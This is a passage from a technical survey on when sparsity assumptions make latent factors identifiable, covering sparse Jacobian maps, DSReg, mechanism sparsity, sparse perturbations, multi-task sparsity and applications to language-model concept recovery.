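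Gupta and colleagues tested the method on digit circles, images of formulas and recordings of spoken digits. Average errors in the motifs were below 10%, with one exception. On the formulas, the model missed many fraction bars, parentheses and plus signs, which were not always necessary for predicting the output. Relaxing the sparsity limit to allow two or three times as many activations often made the model confuse different motifs much more, even though it predicted the labels better. In a fourth task, predicting where cells splice RNA, motifs can overlap, which violates the method's assumptions. The method did better than chance on this task but did not locate the motifs precisely.

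## Sparse maps: when each factor affects few observations

The map from factors to observations can also be sparse, with each factor affecting only a few observed variables. This kind of sparsity suits nonlinear mixing because it restricts which variables each factor affects, not the form of the function connecting them.

### The support of the Jacobian

The Jacobian of the mixing function g is the table of partial derivatives ∂xᵢ/∂zⱼ, with a row for each observed variable and a column for each factor. Its support is the set of positions (i, j) where the derivative is nonzero for at least one setting of the factors. For example, if x₁ = z₁z₂, then ∂x₁/∂z₁ = z₂, which is zero only when z₂ = 0, so (1, 1) is in the support. If (i, j) is outside the support, factor j never affects xᵢ.

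Row i of the support lists the factors that affect xᵢ. Column j lists the variables that factor j affects, called the factor's footprint.

Zheng and colleagues proved in 2022 that a suitable support makes nonlinear ICA identifiable without labels, time indices or any other auxiliary variable. Their theorem concerns independent factors and makes four further assumptions:

1. The mixing function is smooth and invertible, and its inverse is smooth. There are therefore as many observed variables as factors.
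2. The sensitivities vary enough. If r factors affect xᵢ, there are r points at which the i-th rows of the Jacobian are linearly independent. Dependencies must also not cancel out when the learned factors mix the true ones.
3. The support of the learned mixing function is no larger than the true support.
4. For every factor, there is a set of observed variables that this factor affects and that no other factor affects in full. This is structural sparsity.

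Any such model that fits the distribution of x exactly recovers the true factors, up to reordering and an invertible function applied to each one separately. If the factors are Gaussian and g preserves volume, those functions are linear.

Structural sparsity means that no factor's footprint lies inside another's. If the footprint of z₁ lay inside that of z₂, every variable that responds to z₁ would also respond to z₂, so no set of variables could have z₁ as its only common factor. Garfinkle and Hillar's condition on which atoms occur together is the same, with data points in place of observed variables.

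### Why mixing fills the table

Suppose three microphones record three humming machines. Microphone 1 picks up machines 1 and 2, microphone 2 picks up machines 2 and 3, and microphone 3 picks up machines 1 and 3. Only machine 1 reaches both microphones 1 and 3, only machine 2 reaches both microphones 1 and 2, and only machine 3 reaches both microphones 2 and 3. Structural sparsity therefore holds for every factor, even though no microphone records only one machine.

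A wrong model might replace the first two factors with two mixtures of them, u and v, for instance through a 45-degree rotation.

| Observed variable | True factors | After mixing z₁ and z₂ | With one cancellation |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | z₁, z₂ | u, v | u |
| x₂ | z₂, z₃ | u, v, z₃ | u, v, z₃ |
| x₃ | z₁, z₃ | u, v, z₃ | u, v, z₃ |
| Nonzero entries | 6 | 8 | 7 |

Each mixture reaches every microphone that either machine reaches, so the count rises from 6 to 8. In one of the two mixtures, the machines' influences might cancel at microphone 1, which picks up both. The count would then be 7, which is still more than 6.

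The general proof compares supports in the same way. By the chain rule, the learned Jacobian equals the true Jacobian times a matrix T, whose entries are the derivatives of each true factor with respect to each recovered factor.

1. If xᵢ depends on a true factor, and that factor depends on a recovered one, then xᵢ depends on the recovered one. The second assumption guarantees this by excluding cancellation.
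2. Because T is invertible, each true factor has its own partner among the recovered factors it depends on. The learned support therefore contains a relabelled copy of the true support.
3. The learned support is no larger than the true one, so it is exactly that copy.
4. Suppose z₁ also depended on the partner of z₂. Every variable that z₁ affects would then depend on that partner and, by step 3, on z₂. The footprint of z₁ would lie inside that of z₂, which structural sparsity forbids.

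The argument fails if two factors affect the same observations. If microphone 2 is moved so that it also stands between machines 1 and 2, and microphone 3 is placed beside machine 3, the support has five entries, and mixing the first two factors leaves it at five. Sparsity still separates machine 3 from the other two, but it doesn't determine how to separate those two from each other. The horizontal and vertical positions of a small object in an image are likely to have this problem, because both change the same pixels.

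### Which assumptions an analyst can test

Structural sparsity is a condition on the true support, which is hidden. The first three steps of the proof do not use this condition, so if the other assumptions hold, the learned support matches the true one up to the order of its columns even without it. The analyst can therefore check structural sparsity on the learned support. Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) state this recovery of the support as a separate theorem in *Diverse Dictionary Learning*.

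The third assumption concerns training. The true model is one of those that fit the data, so the sparsest perfect fit cannot have a larger support than the truth. But gradient descent cannot minimize a count of nonzero entries, so Zheng and colleagues penalized the sum of absolute values instead. They also applied the penalty to the Jacobian of the learned inverse, which maps x back to the factors, rather than to the Jacobian of the map from factors to x. If each microphone adds the two signals it receives, the Jacobian of g has six nonzero entries and that of its inverse has nine. A small penalty on the inverse's Jacobian therefore does not guarantee that the Jacobian of the map from factors to x has a sparse support.

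To check the second assumption, an analyst can compute a fitted model's Jacobian at many points and see whether its rows vary enough. A linear map fails this check whenever a variable depends on two or more factors, because its Jacobian is the same everywhere.

Invertibility is the hardest to test. If two different settings of the factors produce the same observation, nothing in the observations reveals it.

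Zheng and colleagues' experiments provide only modest evidence for the theorem. In simulations, recovery was best when structural sparsity held, but those data also satisfied several other helpful constraints, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of sparsity. On computer-drawn triangles, the method found four factors that looked like rotation, width, height and grey level, but these were identified by eye, and the true support of the drawing process is unknown.

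### Fewer demands on the support

An earlier model, the sparse variational autoencoder of Moran, Sridhar, Wang and Blei, needs a stricter condition called anchor features. Zheng, Li and colleagues describe these as at least two observed variables per factor, each affected by no other factor. The three machines have no anchors, since every microphone picks up two of them, yet they satisfy structural sparsity. Anchors do have the advantage of producing a visible pattern in the observations, because if two variables are both invertible functions of one factor, and there is no noise, each determines the other exactly.

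*Generalizing Nonlinear ICA Beyond Structural Sparsity* (Zheng and Zhang, 2023) removed the requirement that observed variables and factors be equal in number. Its first theorem allows more variables than factors, as in an image with millions of pixels and a few dozen factors. The map must still be injective, meaning that different settings of the factors always give different observations. Extra variables can help satisfy structural sparsity and can't break it, because a set of variables that singles out a factor still does so when more are added. In the failing example, adding one microphone that picks up only machine 1 and another that picks up only machine 2 would separate the two machines.

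The 2022 theorem also gives no guarantee for any factor if even one violates structural sparsity. One loud speaker who reaches every microphone in a room is enough to break the condition, because every microphone that picks up a quieter speaker also picks up the loud one. Zheng and Zhang handle this case by using information from an auxiliary variable, such as the recording session. They divide the factors into an independent group with a fixed distribution and a second group whose distribution changes with that variable. Factors in the second group may depend on one another and may affect every observation.

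If that group has n factors, the theorem requires at least n + 1 values of the auxiliary variable, and the group's distribution has to change in sufficiently different ways across them. Two loud speakers would require at least three sessions. The analyst can then recover the changing group as a block, and can recover each remaining factor individually if those factors satisfy structural sparsity among themselves. This result relies on more than sparsity, and it does not cover a loud speaker whose distribution never changes.

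Zheng, Li and colleagues study what remains identifiable without any structural condition on the true support. They still require an injective map, varied sensitivities and a learned support no larger than the true one, and they compare groups of observed variables. For example, the groups might be the left and right halves of a photograph, with one object in each half and lighting that affects both. They prove that the recovered factors divide as the true ones do, into those that affect only the left half, only the right half, or both, with no mixing between these sets. Comparing other groups of variables yields smaller blocks, but factors that affect exactly the same variables stay in the same block.

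Recovery is complete when each block contains a single factor. The paper's condition for this is sufficient diversity, which can be met through structural sparsity or either of two alternatives. Under one alternative, a factor qualifies if, in some set of variables that together depend on all the factors, it affects exactly one variable, and every other factor that affects that variable also affects another in the set.

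There is a gap in this result. Its statement does not require independent factors, but the proof treats shared and unshared factors as independent when it shows that the object coordinates contain no trace of the lighting. That step is necessary, as two variables are enough to show:

x₁ = z₁ + sin z₂, x₂ = z₂ + sin z₂.

Here z₂ represents the lighting, and z₁ affects only x₁. If we replace z₁ with ẑ₁ = z₁ + z₂ and keep z₂, then x₁ = ẑ₁ − z₂ + sin z₂, so x₁ still depends on both factors and x₂ on one. The support still has three entries, but ẑ₁ now includes the lighting. If z₁ and z₂ are independent, ẑ₁ and z₂ are correlated, so an analyst who requires independence can reject this alternative. Without that requirement, the ambiguity is the same as in the earlier example of a "dog" feature that occurs only with an "animal" feature.

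The same paper compares a penalty on the Jacobian with a penalty on the code. The researchers added each penalty to three generative models, trained them on three sets of images with known factors, and used two scores to measure how well each coordinate isolates one factor. The Jacobian penalty did better in 17 of 18 comparisons. For a variational autoencoder on rendered 3D shapes, one score was 0.58 with the Jacobian penalty and 0.48 with either the code penalty or no penalty. However, there were only three runs per setting, and several differences were smaller than the variation between runs. Properties such as an object's colour and orientation are also present in every image, so the true code was not sparse. The comparison therefore provides little evidence about data whose factors are often absent.

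### Nested footprints and cancellation

Global factors such as lighting are common, and they affect all the observations that local factors affect. Zheng, Klindt and colleagues (2026) prove in *DSReg* that each factor can still be recovered individually if another assumption has already reduced the ambiguity to a rotation, possibly with reflections. This is the same two-stage strategy used for sparse codes, except that the sparsity assumption now applies to the map.

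Their first stage uses a joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), a network that learns to predict the representation of one observation from the representation of a related one, without reconstructing the observation itself. An earlier theorem by Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero covers LeJEPA, a version whose training pushes the distribution of representations towards a standard Gaussian. If the true factors z are independent standard Gaussians that all change at the same rate over time, the best representation is h = Qz for some rotation Q. As in linear ICA with Gaussian factors, Q cannot be identified from the distribution.

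Among all further rotations of h, DSReg (dependency-sparsity regularization) picks the one for which the Jacobian of x with respect to the rotated coordinates has the smallest support. The theorem requires two conditions. Structural diversity means that no two factors affect exactly the same set of observed variables, though these sets may overlap, lie inside one another or differ in just one variable. The no-cancellation condition means that, for each observed variable, no weighted sum of its nonzero derivatives, with fixed weights that are not all zero, equals zero everywhere.

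Under no-cancellation, the footprint of a mixture is the union of the footprints of its factors. Replacing each mixture with one of its factors, using a different factor for each mixture, can therefore never enlarge the support. If the support stayed the same size, each union would be no larger than the footprint of the factor that replaced it. Among the factors involved in mixing, the one with the smallest footprint replaces a mixture that contains at least one other factor. That other factor's footprint would have to fit inside the smallest one, so the two would be identical, which structural diversity forbids.

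A triangular linear map shows why the theorem needs the no-cancellation condition. Let

x₁ = z₁ + z₂, x₂ = z₂,

with independent standard Gaussian factors. The footprints are {1} and {1, 2}, so they are distinct but nested. Now rotate by 45 degrees, with u₁ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and u₂ = (z₂ − z₁)/√2. The same observations become

x₁ = 1.41u₁, x₂ = 0.71u₁ + 0.71u₂.

The new factors are also independent standard Gaussians, and the map again has three nonzero entries, so neither the distribution of the factors nor the sparsity of the map distinguishes the two explanations. The rotation adds a dependency at x₂ but removes one at x₁, where the effects of u₂ through z₁ and z₂ cancel.

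In the version with sines, the derivatives of x₁ are 1 and cos z₂. Their ratio changes with z₂, so fixed weights cannot make them cancel everywhere. The same rotation then gives four nonzero entries instead of three, so the true factors give fewer nonzero entries than the rotated ones. DSReg can also rule out replacing z₁ with z₁ + z₂, as in the earlier example, because that change is not a rotation.

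Cancellation also matters when no footprint lies inside another. Suppose the three microphones simply add up the signals of their two machines, and those signals are independent standard Gaussians. Mixing two of the machines gives at least seven entries, but a rotation of all three can bring the count back to six:

x₁ = 1.41u₁, x₂ = 0.71u₁ + 1.22u₂, x₃ = 0.71u₁ + 0.41u₂ + 1.15u₃.

Structural sparsity alone therefore does not make linear ICA with Gaussian factors identifiable. Zheng and colleagues have a proposition for that case, but it rules out this rival by also assuming that the learned matrix involves no such cancellations. A second, stricter condition in the same paper allows for cancellation. For every group of factors, the number of variables the group affects, minus the largest number that could cancel, must exceed the number that any one member affects. Machines 1 and 2 together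 reach three microphones, and one possible cancellation leaves two, which is no more than either machine reaches alone. The stricter condition therefore correctly excludes this example.

### How well DSReg recovers factors

DSReg estimates the Jacobian by fitting a small linear regression around each of a set of selected data points, predicting the observed variables from the representation. It then searches for the rotation that minimizes the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients across these local fits. The method needs no decoder or labels.

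Zheng, Klindt and colleagues first tested the method on simulated maps with 8 to 128 factors, known footprints and exact Jacobians. It recovered the factors almost perfectly when their footprints were distinct, even when a global factor's footprint contained all the others. When two factors had identical footprints, the method recovered the plane they span but could not separate them.

Another simulation blended a linear map with a nonlinear one. With a fully linear map, the method returned mixed factors. The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) passed 0.9 once the nonlinear part made up about 10% of the blend, and levelled off when that share reached about 35%. The excluded linear case therefore seems narrow, at least in these simulations.

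The next tests used networks trained on rendered images. As before, R² measures recovery up to a linear map, so rotation cannot change it.

| Images | Factors | R² | MCC before DSReg | MCC after DSReg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured regions that vary in intensity | 8 | 0.92 | 0.63 | 0.96 |
| Objects that move along separate lanes | 8 | 0.92 | 0.59 | 0.96 |
| Rendered 3D shapes | 6 | 0.86 | 0.64 | 0.92 |

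The first two kinds of image give each factor its own region or lane, which favours the method. The 3D shapes are a harder test because the researchers did not design the renderer or control the footprints. But in all three cases they drew the factors from independent Gaussians, as the first stage requires.

On a fourth image set, of small two-dimensional sprites, the first stage worked only partly, with an R² of about 0.53, and MCC after DSReg reached 0.60. A rotation cannot recover information that the representation lacks, so a low MCC may reflect a failure of the first stage even if the footprints are distinct.

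A control experiment supports the claim that the map's sparsity makes the factors identifiable. Starting from exact rotations of Gaussian factors, three standard methods that use only the representation had an MCC of 0.62 to 0.64, no better than an arbitrary rotation. DSReg reached 0.90 from the same starting point because it also used the observations. It did not reach 1 because the sum of absolute values is only a substitute for the count of nonzero entries. In some simulated cases, the sum was smallest for slightly mixed factors, although the count would have identified the true ones.

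Estimated derivatives are also rarely exactly zero, so counting the nonzero ones requires a threshold. Zheng, Klindt and colleagues prove that if the sum of the threshold and the estimation error is small enough, the chosen rotation is close to a correct one. For the two-variable sine example, their constants imply that the sum must be less than about 0.10 to guarantee a rotation within roughly 16 degrees of a correct one. The guarantee is conservative, since the method succeeded at many larger error levels in simulations, but an analyst with real data would not know the constants.

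Larger problems are feasible too. With estimated Jacobians, MCC fell only from 0.85 with 128 simulated factors to 0.82 with 2,048. The local regressions need more neighbouring points than there are factors, and the researchers recommend 1.5 points per factor. They have tested the method only on simulated or rendered data.

### Coordinates, invertibility and superposition

Footprints depend on how the observations are represented. Suppose each of three machines has its own microphone, so the support has three entries and every footprint is distinct. A mixing desk then replaces the recordings with three different weighted sums of them. Anyone who knows the weights can recover the recordings, so no information is lost, but every output now depends on every machine and all the footprints are identical.

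Zheng, Klindt and colleagues report that DSReg fails for this reason after dense random projections of the observed variables. On images, they shrank the data by averaging neighbouring pixels, which preserves location. Sparse codes do not have this problem, because an invertible linear change to the data alters the atoms but not each point's coefficients.

Pixels are natural coordinates for images because objects occupy limited regions. The right coordinates are less clear for a neural network's activations. One can describe a layer by the values of its neurons or by any rotation of them, and a feature may affect few coordinates in one description and all of them in another. If every feature direction has some weight on every neuron, all the features affect the same set of neurons, and the sparsity of the map cannot separate them. An analyst who relies on structural sparsity therefore needs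 a reason to believe that the map is sparse in the chosen coordinates. Zheng and colleagues similarly warn, in their microphone example, that microphones placed close together will each record almost every source.

The theorems on structural sparsity also require an injective map, a condition that images can easily violate. If one object hides another, the hidden object can move without changing any pixel, so its position can't be recovered from the image.

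Wu (2026), in *Beyond ICA*, shows that some identifiability survives without injectivity. This approach replaces sparsity with symmetry breaking, meaning assumptions that leave no way to transform the model without changing the data. The factors follow a mixture of Gaussians, and the mixing function consists of affine pieces. Different pieces may overlap in the data space, so one observation can have several possible causes. Each piece turns each component of the mixture into another Gaussian. The theorem then requires three things:

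- No two combinations of piece and component produce the same Gaussian. The learned model must satisfy this as well as the true one.
- Every piece has a boundary in the data space where it alone starts or stops contributing. The change in density there reveals which Gaussians belong to that piece.
- No affine map except the identity leaves the mixture of factors unchanged.

Under these conditions, the data determine the mixing function and the distribution of the factors up to one affine map. Further conditions, including independence of the factors within each component, reduce the remaining ambiguity to reordering, rescaling and shifting the factors. The function x = |z| fails the second requirement because both of its pieces stop at x = 0.

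The third requirement can hold so weakly that it is of little practical use. In a one-dimensional test by Wu, the sample needed to distinguish the true mixing function from a rival grew from 29 points to 29,211 as the mixture approached symmetry. Even when the theorem applies, if several settings of the factors could have produced an observation, the analyst can recover their probabilities, up to the affine map, but not which setting occurred.

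None of these results covers superposition. A smooth map cannot be injective if there are more factors than observed variables. The first stage of DSReg needs a representation dimension for every factor, and Wu requires equal numbers of factors and observed variables. So none of the theorems on sparse maps described here applies to a 768-dimensional layer that stores 4,096 features, however sparse its map is. The theorems on sparse codes can allow superposition because they require the map to be injective only on sparse codes, not on every possible setting of the factors.

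## Sparse influences: when few factors change or matter at a time

The theorems on sparse codes and sparse maps use a single unordered set of observations. Many data sets have more structure. Video frames come in sequence, a robot's log pairs camera images with the commands it received, and a researcher can write two prompts that differ in one respect. With such data, an analyst can assume sparsity in how factors change, influence one another or affect an outcome. This allows every factor to be present in every observation and affect every observed variable.

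### Mechanism sparsity

*Disentanglement via Mechanism Sparsity Regularization* (Lachapelle, Rodríguez López and colleagues, 2021) studies factors that evolve over time. A mechanism is the rule that sets the distribution of one factor at one time step, given the earlier factors and any recorded actions. It is sparse if it depends on only a few of those factors and actions.

In their example, a camera films a tree, a robot and a ball, and the factors are the three objects' horizontal positions. The robot's next position depends on its current position, the remote control and the tree, which it may hit. The ball's next position depends on its own current position and those of the robot and the tree. The tree's next position depends only on its current one. A graph records these influences, with an arrow from each past factor or action to each present factor it affects.

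The model is xᵗ = f(zᵗ) + noise, where f is smooth and injective. The factors at time t must be independent given the past and the actions, so none can influence another within the same time step. This is weaker than the independence ICA requires, because the robot and the ball may still be correlated through their shared history.

The 2021 theorem covers distributions such as Gaussians with changing means and fixed variances. Its first stage requires the past and the actions to move the means enough that they do not all lie in a flat subspace, such as a plane when there are three factors. Any model that fits the data then recovers the factors up to a linear map. The second stage requires the learned graph to have no more arrows than the true one, because mixing factors tends to add arrows.

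Individual recovery also depends on a graphical criterion. Each factor must be the only common member of some collection of sets, where each set contains one of the following:

- the factors that one action influences;
- the factors that one past factor influences;
- the past factors that influence one factor.

This condition resembles structural sparsity, with actions and time steps in place of observed variables. Dependence over time can satisfy it without any actions. If every factor depends on its own past and no two factors influence each other, then factor i is the only one that both influences i and is influenced by i. The tree, robot and ball meet this condition. If the robot starts to follow the ball, those two influence each other, and the theorem guarantees only that the tree can be separated from the pair.

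### Three factors and three actions

Actions can also satisfy the criterion without any dependence on time. The table lists the actions that influence each factor in an example from the 2021 paper and in two altered versions.

| Factor | Original graph | One arrow moved | One arrow added |
|---|---|---|---|
| z₁ | 1, 2 | 1, 3 | 1, 2, 3 |
| z₂ | 1, 3 | 1, 3 | 1, 3 |
| z₃ | 2, 3 | 2, 3 | 2, 3 |

The original graph has the same pattern as the three machines and microphones, with actions in place of microphones. Each pair of actions shares exactly one factor, so the criterion holds. As before, mixing z₁ and z₂ raises the number of arrows from six to eight.

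If z₁ responds to action 3 instead of action 2, then z₁ and z₂ respond to the same actions, so mixing them leaves the count at six. If they are also Gaussian with equal variances, the data cannot distinguish the true pair from a rotation of it. The third factor is still recoverable.

*Nonparametric Partial Disentanglement via Mechanism Sparsity* (Lachapelle, Rodríguez López and colleagues, 2026) gives a rule for any graph and drops the restriction to particular families of distributions. Once each learned coordinate is matched to a true factor, factor i can depend on coordinate j only if every action that influences factor i also influences factor j. A remote control that moves only the robot is therefore enough to recover the robot's position, even if nothing separates the tree from the ball. For influences over time, the rule applies to both incoming and outgoing arrows.

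Adding an arrow from action 3 to z₁ also breaks the criterion. Every action that influences z₂ or z₃ now also influences z₁, so the rule allows both to depend on the learned version of z₁. But independence rules out this dependence. The first learned coordinate depends only on z₁, and z₁ and z₂ are independent given the action, so z₂ has the same distribution whatever the value of that coordinate. Only one increasing function of the second coordinate can produce this distribution, so the function cannot change with the first coordinate. The same holds for a decreasing function, and for z₃. Failing the criterion is therefore a reason to suspect that the factors are mixed, but it doesn't prove that they are.

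### Why the influences must vary

The theorems also require the effects of each action to vary in direction. Suppose action 1, at strength a, adds a to z₁ and a² to z₂. Near a = 0, it changes almost only z₁, while at a = 1, a small increase in a changes z₂ twice as much as z₁. Every fixed mixture of the two factors is therefore affected at some strength.

If action 1 instead adds a to both factors, it leaves their difference unchanged. An analyst could use the sum and the difference as coordinates, and action 1 would influence only the sum. When all three actions work this way, the three-way rotation from the microphone example keeps six arrows, just as it kept six entries when the microphones simply added up their signals.

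With linear dynamics, sparsity can even favour the wrong factors, as a simple case of an example from the 2026 paper shows. Let z₁ and z₂ be the temperatures of two rooms that exchange heat, measured relative to the outside air:

z₁ᵗ = 0.5z₁ᵗ⁻¹ + 0.3z₂ᵗ⁻¹ + noise, z₂ᵗ = 0.3z₁ᵗ⁻¹ + 0.5z₂ᵗ⁻¹ + noise.

The true graph has four arrows. But the sum and difference of the temperatures each depend only on their own past, with coefficients of 0.8 and 0.2. If the noise terms are independent Gaussians of equal variance, the sum and difference fit the data just as well and need only two arrows.

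In an important special case, each action is an intervention that is either on or off. The analyst knows which intervention applied to each observation but not which factors it targeted. The sparse mechanism shift hypothesis of Schölkopf and colleagues, that only a few mechanisms change at a time, here means that each intervention targets only a few factors. The theorems give conditions under which this is enough to recover the factors.

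A single on-off intervention with two targets does not vary enough, because it produces only one change in the distribution. Lachapelle and colleagues describe two remedies. If the factors depend on their past, the effect of the intervention can vary with the previous state. Otherwise, the analyst can use several interventions known to share the same targets, even if the targets themselves are unknown.

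The simulations used 10 factors, 20 observed variables and a random neural network as the mixing function. The researchers trained a variational autoencoder that learned the graph, with a cap on the number of arrows in the graph. The table gives the mean correlation coefficient (MCC) for data with 10 actions and no dependence on time.

| Chance of each possible arrow | MCC without the cap | MCC with the cap |
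|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.58 | 0.69 |
| 20% | 0.67 | 0.85 |
| 40% | 0.67 | 0.94 |
| 60% | 0.69 | 0.88 |
| 90% | 0.63 | 0.60 |

On the action data, the sparsest graphs did not give the best results. When each arrow has a 10% chance of being present, there is a 35% chance that none of the 10 actions influences a given factor, and the data cannot separate the factors that no action influences. In the time-series data, every factor depended on its own past, and the sparsest graphs gave an MCC of 1.00. The researchers set the cap to the true number of arrows, which an analyst with real data would not know. When they made the influences too uniform to meet the theorem's conditions, sparsity still raised MCC from 0.62 to 0.86 on action data but gave no improvement on time series.

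### Pairs that differ in a few factors

In mechanism sparsity, all the factors may change at every step, and only the graph of influences is sparse. *Weakly Supervised Representation Learning with Sparse Perturbations* (Ahuja, Hartford and Bengio) instead assumes that only a few factors change at a time. The data contain an observation g(z) and altered versions g(z + δ₁), g(z + δ₂) and so on, where each δ is a sparse shift. The analyst knows which shift produced each version, but not which factors it changed or by how much. The factors may have any continuous distribution that covers the whole space, so they need not be independent.

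The method trains an encoder and assigns a guessed shift δ′ to each true shift δ. The encoder's output must change by exactly δ′ whenever the factors change by δ, whatever their starting values. If the true shifts and the guessed shifts each span the factor space, the encoder recovers the factors up to a linear map and a constant.

This first stage needs a further technical assumption about the encoder, to rule out distortions that leave the shifts unchanged. For example, if one factor always shifts by 1, the encoder could return z + 0.1 sin(2πz) instead of z. The sine repeats every unit, so the output also shifts by 1, and the distortion can't be detected from the shifts. Shifts of different sizes would also help, because a smoothly varying slope cannot repeat at intervals of both 1 and √2.

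Sparsity then removes the linear mixing. If ẑ = Az + c, a shift δ changes the output by Aδ. When δ moves only factor j, Aδ is a multiple of column j of A. A guessed shift with one nonzero entry can match Aδ only if that column has one nonzero entry. If this holds for every column, the invertible matrix A can only reorder and rescale the factors.

Some perturbations always move several factors together, as when a diagonal push changes both of a ball's coordinates. If each perturbation moves one ball, the method separates the balls but leaves each ball's coordinates mixed. The analyst must also know which perturbations act on the same block of factors, but doesn't need to know which factors the block contains.

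Overlapping blocks can separate the factors within a block. Suppose some perturbations move both coordinates of one ball, while others move the horizontal coordinates of two balls or their vertical coordinates. The first kind implies that the learned horizontal position of ball 1 depends only on that ball's two coordinates, and the second implies that it depends only on the horizontal positions of the two balls. Together, they imply that it depends only on the horizontal position of ball 1. With four factors, the blocks {1, 2}, {2, 3}, {3, 4} and {4, 1} form the same ring that identifies the atoms of a dictionary, and two perturbations per block are enough to recover all four factors.

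Ahuja and colleagues tested the method on rendered images of balls and again measured MCC.

| Balls | Factors | One coordinate at a time | Adjacent pairs of coordinates | All pairs of coordinates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 0.99 | 0.71 | 0.86 |
| 3 | 6 | 0.98 | 0.82 | 0.91 |
| 4 | 8 | 0.98 | 0.87 | 0.93 |

The lower scores for pairs seem to come from training. When one ball moved by c, the encoder's estimate of its position moved by only about c/2, and its estimates for the stationary balls shifted slightly in the opposite direction. The researchers show that the loss has zero gradient at this solution, so training can stall there.

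The image experiments also used only one perturbation per image, whereas the theorem assumes that every perturbation is applied to every example. In simulations with 20 factors, where each perturbation changed a single factor, using one perturbation per example reduced MCC from 0.99 to 0.88 for Gaussian factors and to 0.82 for uniform ones.

### Sparse changes over time

Ordinary video provides pairs of frames without anyone having to perturb the scene, but several factors may change a little between frames. *Towards Nonlinear Disentanglement in Natural Data with Temporal Sparse Coding* (Klindt et al., 2021) uses a softer form of sparsity. As Ahuja and colleagues explain, the paper's model assumes that each factor's change follows a Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak at zero and heavier tails than a Gaussian, so most changes are small and a few are large.

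This distribution distinguishes the true factors from rotated ones. The log-probability of a step falls in proportion to the sum of the absolute changes. If one factor moves by 1 and the other stays still, that sum is 1. After a 45-degree rotation, both coordinates move by 0.71 and the sum rises to 1.41. A Gaussian model would use the sum of squared changes, which is 1 in both cases, so it would assign them the same probability.

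The method needs only the order of the observations, but it assumes that the factors evolve independently, which is false when, for example, a robot pushes a ball. Lachapelle and colleagues tested the method on time series whose factors influence one another. On the data where their own sparsity cap gave no improvement, the method reached an MCC of 0.59, or 0.71 when they tuned it using the true factors.

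### Tasks that depend on few factors

Labels can be used instead of changes to identify the factors. Suppose there are many prediction tasks, each with a target that is a weighted sum of the factors, w·z. If the tasks' weight vectors span the factor space, a representation that predicts all the targets linearly must contain the factors up to a linear map. Lachapelle and colleagues showed in 2023 that sparse weights can remove the ambiguity left by this linear map.

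For example, if one task depends only on z₁ and another only on z₂, rotating the factors by 45 degrees raises the number of nonzero weights from two to four. But if most tasks depend on z₁ + z₂, the rotated coordinates need fewer nonzero weights, so sparsity favours them.

The tasks must therefore use different combinations of factors. They differ enough if, for every factor, the tasks that ignore it use all the other factors between them. Xu and colleagues adapted the same condition for absent factors, with observations in place of tasks.

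### Applications to language models

Differences between prompts suit language models because two versions of a sentence may differ in only one or two properties. Many properties of a text are always present, so a code for them is dense. Every sentence, for example, is in some language and has some degree of formality.

Joshi and colleagues (2025) use this idea in the sparse shift autoencoder, which they trained on differences between the embeddings of paired texts in Llama 3.1, a language model. Suppose a text's activation vector is Dz, where the columns of D are concept directions and z contains the text's concept values. If the paired text has values z̃, the difference between their activation vectors is D(z̃ − z). Values that are the same in both texts cancel, so z̃ − z is sparse if few concepts changed. The problem is then ordinary dictionary learning on the differences. The pairs may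 vary in several unknown concepts at once, so they don't need labels.

The method can't separate concepts that always change together, as with atoms that always occur together. To separate language from formality, for example, it needs some pairs that change language but not formality and others that do the reverse. The method recovers directions of change, so by itself it doesn't determine what level of formality counts as zero.

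*Causal Differentiating Concepts* (Goyal, Daumé and colleagues) starts from a model's behaviour instead of edited texts. In the running example, a language model is given a short biography and predicts whether the person earns a six-figure salary. It usually answers yes for lawyers and no for painters, and for occupations with middling pay its answer depends on the person's gender. This gives four classes of behaviour: high pay, low pay, medium pay for men, and medium pay for women. Gender is the one concept that has to change to turn one of the last two behaviours into the other, so it is the causal differentiating concept between them.

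The method compresses the activations into a few coordinates ẑ and trains them in two ways:

1. A linear layer must predict the behaviour class from ẑ. If the log-probabilities of the classes really are linear in the concepts, up to a shared constant, this recovers the concepts up to a linear map and a constant.
2. For each pair of classes, the method guesses a shift in one coordinate and looks for an example from each class that differ by that shift. The guessed shifts must together cover all the coordinates.

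Only differences between class scores affect the predicted probabilities, so m classes can determine at most m − 1 concepts. The paper's theorem states that the two requirements together are enough to recover the concepts up to order and scale, provided every concept is the differentiating one for some pair of classes.

The second requirement is weaker than Ahuja and colleagues' because a single matching pair of examples satisfies it. Suppose the two medium-pay classes cover a range of values on both concepts. One example from each might lie at (−0.5, −0.1) and (0.5, 0.1), with gender as the first coordinate and occupation as the second. Their difference, (1, 0.2), becomes a shift in one coordinate after a rotation of 11 degrees. If the high-pay and low-pay classes are also broad, they contain pairs that differ only along the other rotated axis. The objective can then reach zero even though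 the learned coordinates slightly mix the two concepts, so the guarantee is more convincing for concepts with a few discrete values.

The method still recovered concepts well in simulations where they were continuous. The table compares its MCC with those of two versions without the one-coordinate requirement.

| Concepts | Mixing function | Reconstruction only | Reconstruction and prediction | Full method |
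|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | linear | 0.76 | 0.60 | 0.99 |
| 2 | nonlinear, sparse | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.91 |
| 2 | nonlinear, dense | 0.67 | 0.76 | 0.92 |
| 3 | linear | 0.77 | 0.65 | 0.94 |
| 3 | nonlinear, sparse | 0.74 | 0.77 | 0.90 |
| 3 | nonlinear, dense | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.89 |

With three concepts and dense nonlinear mixing, the requirement added only 0.03.

In their language-model tests, Goyal and colleagues used DistilBERT, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 7B. One test combined real biographies with simulated answers, so the researchers knew that gender and pay level determined the behaviour. They report that their method recovered these concepts better than sparse autoencoders. A case study of refusals had no such ground truth. The researchers sorted prompts into three classes by how likely Llama was to refuse them and learned two coordinates, the most that three classes can determine. They compared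 the coordinates with categories the method had not seen: harmful prompts, harmless prompts, and harmless prompts that look harmful. They acknowledge that their sparsity assumption cannot be verified in this setting.

### Choosing what data to collect

The methods differ in what the analyst has to collect and in what else must be true.

| Evidence | What the analyst needs | What must be sparse | Main further assumption |
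|---|---|---|---|
| Time order alone | Observations in sequence | Changes at each step, or influences between factors | Factors evolve independently, or their influences vary enough |
| Actions or interventions | A record of which one applied to each observation | The targets of each action | Factors are independent given the past and the actions |
| Perturbed pairs | Versions of the same example before and after each shift | The factors that each shift changes | The same shifts apply throughout the data |
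| Several tasks | Labels for many tasks | The factors that each task uses | Targets are linear in the factors |
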